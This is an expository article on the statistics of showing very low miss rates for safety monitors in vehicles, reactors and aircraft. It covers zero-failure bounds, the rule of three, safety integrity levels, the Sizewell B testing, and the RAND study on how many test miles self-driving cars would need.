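# Statistical confidence in very low miss rates of safety monitors

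## What counts as a missed hazard, and in what unit is its rate stated?

A safety monitor is a component that checks an automated system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when the situation is hazardous. Cars, trains, chemical plants and nuclear reactors all have them. Anyone relying on a monitor first needs to know how often it fails to act when it should. The tolerable rate is usually very low, for instance one missed hazard in ten thousand, which makes it hard to test. A monitor that meets this requirement and one that is ten times worse will both very probably catch every hazard in a test of one hundred. Working out how much testing would tell them apart is a statistical problem, but it requires first defining the failure rate, because engineers count failures in several units and can't convert between them without further data.

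*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional safety monitor as a fault-tolerance mechanism. The monitor observes a system's inputs, states, outputs and surroundings, and compares them with safety properties that experts specified beforehand. It is placed at the points where a bad decision would otherwise pass downstream.

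### Misses and false alarms

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a self-driving vehicle. A main controller uses camera, radar and laser data to propose a trajectory. A checker examines the proposal, and if it rejects it, a selector hands the vehicle to a fallback channel that brings it to a state of minimal risk. The monitor inside the checker outputs either "allow" or "intervene". The correct output is "intervene" if following the proposed trajectory would violate a safety condition that the assessors fixed in advance, and "allow" otherwise.

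A miss, or false negative, is an "allow" where the right output was "intervene". A false alarm is the reverse. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log with one of each, two entries apart. At 14.8 metres per second, 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, the monitor intervenes although the vehicle could safely have carried on. Two entries later the gap is 20.9 metres, the closing speed is the same, and the monitor allows the proposal although it should have stepped in. (Deciding afterwards which output was right takes some care, since braking changes what would have happened next.)

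*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes misses, which reduce safety, from false alarms, which reduce availability, the system's ability to carry out its mission. A monitor that always intervenes never misses a hazard, but it keeps the vehicle from operating. False alarms can also be dangerous, as when a car brakes hard for nothing in dense traffic. A low miss rate is therefore not enough to make a monitor usable, though it is the part of the case for a monitor that is hardest to prove by testing.

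The definition of a miss also needs a deadline, because an alarm that comes too late to help counts as a miss. For a braking monitor, the deadline is the last moment at which braking can still avoid the collision.

Here a *demand* means the whole occasion on which a hazard is present and the monitor should act, whereas Salako and Muhammad treat every run of the monitor as a separate demand. If a monitor runs ten times a second and a hazard lasts two seconds, the twenty runs make one demand, and the monitor has missed it only if none of them triggered the brakes in time.

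This choice can greatly change the stated rate. The worked example in the same paper has 50,000 runs with two false alarms and two misses, or one miss per 25,000 runs. Most of those runs presumably contained no hazard to miss. If only 100 of them contained one, the monitor failed in 2 cases out of 100. Salako and Muhammad state that their error probabilities are unconditional, so the denominator includes the harmless runs. The *miss probability* is the conditional probability that the monitor misses, given a demand, so only demands belong in its denominator.

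### From demands to hours and miles

A vehicle owner, or a regulator, cares less about the fraction of hazards missed than about how often a missed hazard turns up in operation. That is the *missed-hazard rate*, in misses per hour or per mile. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses both kinds of figure: a probability of failure on demand for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and a failure rate per hour for busier ones. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, link the two with a simple product, which in the present vocabulary is:

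missed-hazard rate = demand rate × miss probability

The example throughout is an invented braking monitor on a road vehicle, with round numbers. The vehicle meets a hazard once per 10,000 miles, and the monitor may miss at most one hazard per 100 million miles. The vehicle meets 10,000 hazards in that distance, so the monitor's miss probability per hazard must be at most 1 in 10,000.

The demand rate in this calculation depends on the main controller, because a less capable one gets the vehicle into trouble more often. At one hazard per 1,000 miles, the same monitor would need a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 to meet the same requirement per mile. Lundteigen and colleagues give an industrial example, a plant's flare system in which a valve must open when gas pressure climbs too high. They allow one hazardous event in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the valve function may fail in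 5 of 1,000 demands, and with twenty demands a year, in only 5 of 10,000.

Those figures only add up because there is something behind the valve. A mechanical element opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure, and the arithmetic implies that it fails about once in 100 demands. Most real systems have some such second chance, so the identity needs another factor:

rate of harm = demand rate × miss probability × probability that a miss leads to harm

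If one missed hazard in ten ended in a collision, the braking monitor at its limit would allow one collision per billion miles. The other nine would cause no collision because another component caught the error, the other driver swerved, or the overlooked pedestrian stayed on the pavement. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) attempts to measure this masking from driving data. Its target is one collision per million hours, ten times better than its assumed human rate of one severe accident per 100,000 hours. Using data from German highways, the model estimates that meeting this target requires a perception error rate below 1 in 100,000.

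There are two reasons to be careful about relying on the last factor. First, it has to describe the hazards that the monitor *misses*, which may be worse than the average hazard. If the monitor fails mostly at high speed, more of its misses will cause harm. Second, the designer often can't control it. In one set of simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), perception failed with probability 1 in 10,000 in every hazardous state. Making the driving policy's failure rates ten times lower cut the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours from 0.018 to 0.006, a factor of three. This is probably because a better driving policy doesn't help with hazards that the perception system never reported.

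### How small the required numbers are

Safety engineers grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen and colleagues list the bands for industrial process plants:

| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
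| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The braking monitor's 1 in 10,000 is the upper limit of level 4. Railway engineers use the hourly column and call its values tolerable hazard rates. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, translate level 4 into one failure in 100,000 years. That fits the strict end of the band; the lenient end is nearer one in 11,000 years. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, adopt a tolerable rate of one false "no obstacle" signal in 10 million hours for a detector on driverless low-speed freight trains, because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. That rate is a proposal that the railway standards had not yet adopted.

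The two columns of the table agree only if a demand comes about once in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the braking monitor meets a hazard every 333 hours, and its permitted one miss per 100 million miles comes to about 3 misses in 10 million hours. That is a level 2 requirement by the hourly column, but the same miss rate counted per demand is at the edge of level 4. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change the level a function has to reach, so anyone who reads "SIL 4" in a sales document needs to know which column it came from.

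### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Developers of machine-learning systems usually report accuracy, the share of all outputs that were right. For rare hazards, this figure is almost useless to an assessor. If the braking monitor were replaced with a box that never raises an alarm, the box would miss every hazard. Scored once per mile, it would still be right on 9,999 of every 10,000 miles, an accuracy of 99.99 percent. Scored ten times a second, with each hazard lasting two seconds, the same box would have an accuracy of about 99.9998 percent, because the uneventful driving would be counted as many more correct outputs.

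Medical researchers call this the accuracy paradox. *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer* gives a simple example: if 10 percent of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90 percent accurate. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a real model, a screening test for opioid misuse, that was 86.7 percent accurate but caught 87 people who misused opioids and missed 139. After its developers moved the alarm threshold, accuracy fell to 83.6 percent, but the model caught 116 and missed 110.

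Comparing an accuracy figure with a safety target does not by itself show that a system fails to meet the target. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues make roughly this comparison when they observe that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which falls short of the railway rates. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare the roughly 1 percent error of the best image classifiers on a standard benchmark with requirements such as 1 failure in 100 million driving hours. The gap is so wide that their conclusion is probably right, but errors per image and failures per hour are different units. A hazard on the road appears in many successive images, so a classifier that errs on one image in a hundred might catch nearly every hazard, or might fail on every image of one particular kind of lorry. Finding out which requires a count of demands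 and misses.

### Profile, independence and confidence

A monitor's miss probability depends on the mix of situations it meets. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the situations that a system meets in real use. The operational design domain lists the conditions under which the system is supposed to work, such as night driving, and the profile adds how often each occurs. Suppose the braking monitor misses 1 hazard in 100,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night. If 1% of hazards occur at night, its overall miss probability is about 1 in 50,000 and it passes comfortably. If 30% do, the probability is about 1 in 3,300 and the same software fails. The miss probability also depends on the main controller, whose mistakes create many of the demands on the monitor. Guerin and colleagues therefore hold that an evaluation is valid only for one specific model in one specific domain.

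Tests are *independent* when the outcome of one does not change the probability of a miss in another. Twenty passes by the same parked lorry in the same light are hardly independent, because a monitor that misses the lorry once will probably miss it again. Salako and Muhammad assume that successive runs of their monitor are independent, but concede that this is approximate at best. The simplest calculations all make the same assumption.

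What those calculations produce is a *confidence bound*, an upper limit on the miss probability. A 95 percent bound comes from a procedure that would give a limit below the true value in at most 5 percent of repeated tests. The definition goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* draws the distinction on which it turns: the procedure has a success rate over many uses, whereas the one interval that an assessor has computed is fixed, and it either contains the true value or does not. **A bound with 95 percent confidence is therefore not a bound that has a 95 percent probability of being true.**

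This is not hair-splitting. Imagine 1,000 monitor designs, of which 10 are far better than required and 990 are slightly too bad. All go through a test that a slightly bad monitor passes by luck 5 times in 100. The ten good designs pass, and so do about fifty of the others. For every one of those sixty the manufacturer may claim with 95 percent confidence that it meets the requirement, and the claim is true of one in six. Had most of the designs been good to begin with, nearly all the claims would have been true. To get from confidence to a probability, an assessor has to add a judgement about how common good monitors were before the test. (Some authors, Salako and Muhammad among them, use "confidence" for exactly that kind of probability, so the word needs checking wherever it appears.)

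*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found that participants often misread confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. Even careful readers forget that the 95 percent holds only when every assumption behind the calculation holds. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress this condition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If the test hazards came from the wrong profile, or half of them were repeats of the other half, the procedure may go wrong far more often than 5 times in 100, with no visible change in the reported bound.

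## How many tests without a miss are needed to bound the miss probability?

A braking monitor that misses 1 hazard in 10,000, the most it is allowed, would pass a test of 100 hazards without a miss about 99% of the time. A monitor with ten times that miss rate would pass about 90% of the time, and one that misses 1 hazard in 50 would still pass about 13% of the time. Passing is therefore strong evidence only against miss rates much higher than the limit. The *zero-failure bound* is the miss probability above which a monitor would be unlikely to pass. Solving the same equation for the number of tests gives the test length needed to support a required limit.

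### The derivation

Let p be the miss probability. The monitor catches a single hazard with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that it catches all of n hazards is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Now take a monitor exactly at the limit of what is tolerable, and ask how long the test must be before such a monitor has only a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

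For the braking monitor, p is 0.0001. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 (−2.99573) by the logarithm of 0.9999 (−0.000100005) gives 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 demands without a miss. Any monitor worse than the limit then has less than a 5 percent chance of passing, as 95 percent confidence requires. For 99 percent confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 46,050 demands.

An assessor who already has a test result can solve the same equation for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the test of 100 hazards, the limit is 2.95 percent. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes this as a series of hypothesis tests, in which the assessor rejects every value of p that would have made a run without a miss too unlikely and reports the largest value not rejected.

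For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and the formula shrinks to

n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor misses no hazards in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. For 99 percent confidence, it is replaced by the logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) note in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that the approximation slightly overstates the bound. With ten tests it gives 30 percent, against an exact 26 percent, and with thousands the difference is negligible. A monitor with a miss probability of 3/n would miss three hazards on average in n tests, and would miss none about one time in twenty.

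| Miss probability to be shown | Demands without a miss, 95 percent | Demands without a miss, 99 percent | Time for the 99 percent test at one minute per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 32 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 320 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 8.8 years |
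| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 88 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 880 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

Each step down the table sets a target ten times stricter and requires ten times as many demands, because misses become ten times rarer and the test has to run ten times longer before one is likely to appear. The number of demands rises much more slowly across the table, as the confidence level increases, because each successful demand multiplies a bad monitor's chance of having no misses so far by the same factor. For a monitor with a miss probability of 1 in 10,000, the first 29,956 demands bring that chance down to 1 in 20, and the next 29,956 bring it down to 1 in 400. Doubling the test therefore raises confidence from 95 percent to 99.75 percent for the same target, but it only halves the bound on p if confidence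 stays at 95 percent.

The zero-miss test rarely passes a bad monitor, but it can also fail a good one. A monitor that misses exactly 1 hazard in 10,000 meets the requirement but fails the 29,956-demand test 95 percent of the time. A monitor with one-tenth that miss rate passes about three times in four. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a monitor must miss no more than about 1 hazard in 584,000, a rate 58 times lower than the requirement. Test plans that allow one or two misses pass more good monitors but take longer.

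### The Sizewell B protection system

Nuclear engineers have used this arithmetic on real software. Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, has two systems that can shut it down in an emergency. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, describes a computer-based primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers that covers the more likely ones. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000). Here, a demand is a plant fault that requires a shutdown, and a miss is a failure to shut down.

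The original requirement for the primary system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts who evaluated the software did not think the evidence supported this figure. They had records of how the manufacturer had produced the code and a very large static analysis (examining the code without running it), though some of the more complex parts could not be analyzed this way. They also had intensive tests, but the formula could not be applied to them because they did not follow the mix of demands expected in operation. The experts settled on 1 in 1,000, which a second review of the whole plant's safety case found to be enough.

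Sizewell's software underwent a proper statistical test after licensing. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the test used 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at the 99 percent confidence that the British nuclear regulator recommends. The minimum in the table is 4,603. Littlewood, however, calculates that 1 in 10,000 would need about 46,000 demands and says the software went through such a test. The smaller figure is more believable because it fits the claim that was accepted. The discrepancy matters because 5,000 successes give over 99 percent confidence in 1 in 1,000 but only 39 percent confidence in the original 1 in 10,000.

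IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, lists the conditions for this kind of calculation. The tests must be independent and follow the operational profile, the testers must notice any failure, and there must be more than 100 tests, all successful. Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, describes statistical testing in much the same terms, so the approach is still in use.

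A reactor protection system suits these conditions unusually well. It normally resets after each shutdown, so each test can start from the same internal state. The correct output is also easy to determine, because every simulated fault should cause a shutdown. If the response does not depend on the time since the last reset, testers can run the demands back to back, without years of quiet operation in between. The correct output is harder to determine for the braking monitor, because it depends on distances, speeds and what the other driver is about to do.

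Even for a nuclear plant, getting the mix of test demands right takes work. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, warn that a plant model must produce inputs with the right distribution, not just inputs that could really occur. In a 2016 example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 successful tests spread over five kinds of demand support a miss probability bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind, which the testers expect to make up 0.2 percent of demands. If that kind makes up 10.2 percent in operation, the same 3,000 successes support a bound of only 4 in 100, because six tests cannot rule out a very high miss probability on that kind of demand. Testers who suspected the problem beforehand could have kept the bound near 2 in 1,000 by adding 300 tests of the rarest kind.

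### Failure rates near one in a billion per hour

For systems that run continuously, such as the computers that fly an airliner, the requirement is a failure rate per hour, and the test result is a number of hours without failure. The bound has the same form. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours without failure. The rate usually quoted for catastrophic failures in airliners is 1 in a billion per hour. Showing that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years.

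The requirement is reasonable, even though it looks extreme. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a system that meets the requirement, would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. An airliner carries many such systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated the test time for a system allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Testers who run a single copy of the system until it fails should expect to wait 1.14 million years. The expected wait is 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. A test with no failures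 would have to run three times as long to give 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement. Fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli then examine two ways of avoiding the long test. One uses the history of repairs. Developers run a program until it fails, fix the bug, and run it again, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rates and extends it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extend that curve and estimate that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because the last bugs show up almost as rarely as the failures that the test was supposed to rule out.

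The other way to reduce the testing needed is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and a vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently, joint failures are so rare that modest tests of each version would be enough. But independence also needs evidence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

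Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They prefer to work with the probability of future failure, so they need a starting belief about the failure rate, and they choose one meant to represent complete ignorance: all rates count as equally plausible. A run of t₀ hours without failure then multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λt₀), which leaves little weight on high rates. Averaging over what remains gives

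probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion failure-free hours. Under the same starting belief, there is a 5 percent probability that the true failure rate exceeds 3/t₀. This matches the zero-failure bound, but here the 5 percent is a probability about the particular system being tested. The two bounds would differ under a different starting belief.

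Littlewood and Strigini also consider what engineers might offer in place of test hours, such as a development method's good record. If we again start from ignorance, a method that has produced an adequate system n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of doing so the next time. Ten successes out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next system is inadequate, and few methods have a documented record even that long. Engineers might also offer a mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system or the world around it. Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining such evidence would let engineers justify somewhat higher reliability, but still far short of the 1-in-a-billion level.

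Such reliability may still be attainable. American telephone exchanges, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from long use of very many copies, so it was available only after the decision to install them.

The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could verify one, and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this kept the extreme requirement but certified software by a method that could not show the software met it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that others had since cited their argument to defend this practice.

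### What the argument assumes

The arithmetic of the two 1993 papers is hard to fault, so any objection to their conclusion has to challenge a premise. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same probability of failure regardless of what came before, which works in favour of testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider independence reasonable where demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them, but they point out that failures can also cluster when a run of similar inputs passes through a region that the software handles badly. Someone who rejects independence for this reason will usually need more tests.

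Other assumptions make testing look weaker than it might be. Both papers treat the system under test as a black box, meaning that the tester records only whether it failed, not how it works or how close it came to failing. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini contrasts this with clear-box assessment, which predicts the failure rate from the design and its parts. He considers clear-box assessment useful for guiding a design but does not much trust its predictions for complex systems. He thinks simple safety monitors are the most promising exception because some of them may contain no design error that causes misses. This is less likely for monitors that work in more complex surroundings, such as road traffic.

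An assessor can also drop the premise that nothing is known about the monitor before the test. Earlier evidence can shorten the test, but for extreme targets nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants a median life of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

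For a safety monitor, though, the weakest premise is a different one. The alarming numbers of years come from systems that can fail at any moment. A flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, and each of them is an opportunity to fail. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate what happens when inputs arrive less often and each test still takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in operation | Expected time to the first failure under test |
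|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The requirement per hour is the same in every row. They did not think slower systems would help much, because these usually need more computing time per input and someone also has to check each answer. They also excluded such systems from their paper, since engineers do not usually class them as real-time systems. But a monitor that has to act only when a hazard appears is close to the bottom of that table. The braking monitor meets one hazard in 333 hours of driving. If each hazard lasts two seconds, all 29,956 demands in its test last less than 17 hours in total, so the difficulty is obtaining that many realistic and independent hazards.

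Under the 1993 argument, a requirement of 1 in 10,000 per demand is therefore still feasible to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more generally that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one case that matters, though probably not in every case. There is no fixed limit on the reliability an assessor can show, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. British nuclear guidelines around 1990 did not let anyone assume better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and later writers often read a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 into Littlewood and Strigini's paper. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that they had claimed no such limit and that applying one to all systems would be absurd.

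Running many tests has also become much easier. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a model that estimates reliability from software running on simulated hardware, which could allow very large numbers of tests at once. Testers might then run ten thousand copies instead of Butler and Finelli's ten. Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have extended what testing can show, but they expect the main limits to become doubts about whether the test equipment presents the right demands and whether the *oracle*, the mechanism that decides if an output was correct, can be trusted.

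Those doubts do not shrink as the number of tests grows. Suppose the simulator for the braking monitor never produces one type of hazard, which makes up 1 in 5,000 of the hazards on real roads, and the monitor always misses it. The true miss probability is then at least twice what the requirement allows, and a billion simulated demands would not reveal it. Stricter targets require a more complete simulator. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail in no more than 1 in a billion demands. At a tenth of a second per demand, a thousand computers could run the 4.6 billion tests needed for 99 percent confidence in less than a week. But anyone relying on the result would also need grounds for believing that the simulation leaves out fewer than one in a billion of the demands a real plant would make.

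## How many miles does the bound require?

The 29,956 hazards that the braking monitor has to catch are easy to count in a simulator. On a public road, testers have to drive until the hazards turn up, and at one hazard per 10,000 miles that takes 299.56 million miles. They can reach the same figure without counting hazards at all, because the bound for failures per hour works equally well per mile. If misses occur independently at a constant average rate, their number over any distance follows a *Poisson distribution*, the usual model for counts of rare events, and at 95 percent confidence

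required miles = 3 / target rate per mile

For a target of one miss per 100 million miles, this gives 300 million miles without a miss.

The two calculations agree because the demand rate cancels out. If the vehicle met ten times as many hazards per mile, the test would need 300,000 of them, but the vehicle would meet them in the same 300 million miles.

Counting hazards instead of miles therefore doesn't reduce the evidence needed. It saves time only if testers can stage hazards faster than they would meet them on the road. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the road test would take almost 14 years. If a crew on a test track could stage one hazard every ten minutes, 30,000 of them would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of round-the-clock work. But the crew would have to stage the hazards in the proportions in which they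 occur on the road. Testers would also have to find out how often hazards occur per mile of driving, because the track test measures the probability of missing a hazard, while the requirement is a rate of misses per mile. Ordinary driving supplies both the mix and the frequency, as long as the test roads resemble the ones where the vehicle will operate.

### The RAND study

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a much-cited report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did this kind of calculation for whole self-driving cars. They counted deaths, injuries and crashes, not misses. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, when 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without any failure to show that their rate is no higher than the human one, how far to estimate their rate to within 20 percent, and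 how far to show that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate. The answers, at 95 percent confidence, were:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
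| Rate 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the zero-failure bound, 2.996 divided by the benchmark rate. Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

The second row depends on how many failures, in this case deaths, the testers see. After x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20 percent requires 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

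For the third row, with H as the human rate and λ as the true rate of the cars, the formula is

miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits to 5 percent the risk of accepting cars that are no better than human drivers. The 0.842 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning that cars that really are 20 percent better have an 80 percent chance of passing. Without the 0.842, the requirement falls from 11 billion to 5 billion miles, but such cars would then fail half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. An improvement of 5 percent takes 215 billion miles, which the fleet would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

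Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show, before autonomous cars go on sale, that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They consider their figures optimistic, partly because they treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. That decline has not continued. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with 1.34 in 2022. The higher 2022 rate lowers the zero-failure requirement to about 224 million miles.

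The website Driverless Future also objected that the benchmark should count fatal crashes, not deaths, because one crash can kill several people. This is right, and counting crashes also suits the Poisson model better, since deaths in the same crash are not independent. But the correction is small. Using 2015 figures, Driverless Future calculates 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and a requirement of 291 million miles.

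### Small crash counts

Kalra and Paddock's second and third answers use the normal distribution to approximate the Poisson. The approximation is good for large counts but poor for small ones, where the Poisson is lopsided. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used it to conclude that testing would take billions of miles. He proposes an exact method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. By his calculation, showing that a fleet beats human drivers takes only millions of miles in California, the United States as a whole and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where the human rate is already very low.

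The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula, and it hardly affects the figures in the billions. Kalra and Paddock limit the approximation to tests with more than 30 expected failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 5-billion-mile test would have about 43 expected deaths. The other two tests would have 96 and 99. An exact Poisson calculation for the 11-billion-mile test gives about 13 billion miles, so the approximation slightly understated the distance required.

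The approximation does fail for larger improvements, which Kalra and Paddock also plot. Once the cars are more than about 31 percent better than human drivers, the expected number of deaths in the test drops below 30. For cars that are 90 percent better, the formula gives 70 million miles, which is too low because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million. The exact answer is about 435 million miles, with one death allowed, so correcting the mistake makes the test longer where Young's objection applies.

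Young's requirements are smaller mainly because he asks about fleets with few or no fatal crashes, which is close to the question in the first row of the table. His mid-P method is also more lenient, since it counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a fleet with no fatal crashes, this replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 2.3, which lowers the requirement from 275 million miles to about 211 million. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers has a 10 percent chance of covering 211 million miles without a death, compared with 5 percent for 275 million.

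In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini makes the more basic complaint that the RAND study reasons as if nobody knew anything about a car except its accident-free mileage. Nobody would develop such a car without taking precautions, and those precautions give an assessor some confidence before the first mile. He would rather ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

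### Estimating hazards and misses separately

A rate per mile has two factors, and testers can estimate each from its own data. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work this out for a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road, where stationary objects sometimes block the lane. The car's perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object many times a second, and the car brakes as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold. It hits the object only if every estimate stays too long until there is no room left to brake. This gives

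collisions per kilometre = objects per kilometre × probability of missing an object

Successive estimates tend to be wrong together, so multiplying their error probabilities would underestimate the miss probability. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead put an upper bound on the error probability of a single estimate and use it for the whole approach. This works because the chance that all the estimates fail can't be higher than the chance that any particular one fails. If the errors were independent, the true miss probability would be far lower than this bound.

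If the bound on objects is wrong in at most a share α₁ of repeated tests, and the bound on misses in at most a share α₂, then at least one is wrong in at most a share α₁ + α₂. When both are correct, their product is an upper limit on the collision rate, so the product has confidence 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Testers can divide the permitted error between the two data sets as they like. In the paper's example, fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre and a miss probability below 0.001 give fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres.

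Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculate sample sizes for a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, at 90 percent confidence. They split the target into at most 0.001 objects per kilometre and a miss probability of at most 0.001, and assume the true values are half these limits. They divide the allowed 10 percent error into 8 percent for the miss probability and 2 percent for the object rate, and so need 15,922 detection samples and 26,498 kilometres of observed road. The data then have an 80 percent chance of confirming each limit, and about a 64 percent chance of confirming both if the two data sets are independent. A direct road test at the same confidence would need 2.3 million kilometres without a collision, and the same car would pass about 56 percent of the time. The two-part method needs about 87 times less road for roughly the same chance of success.

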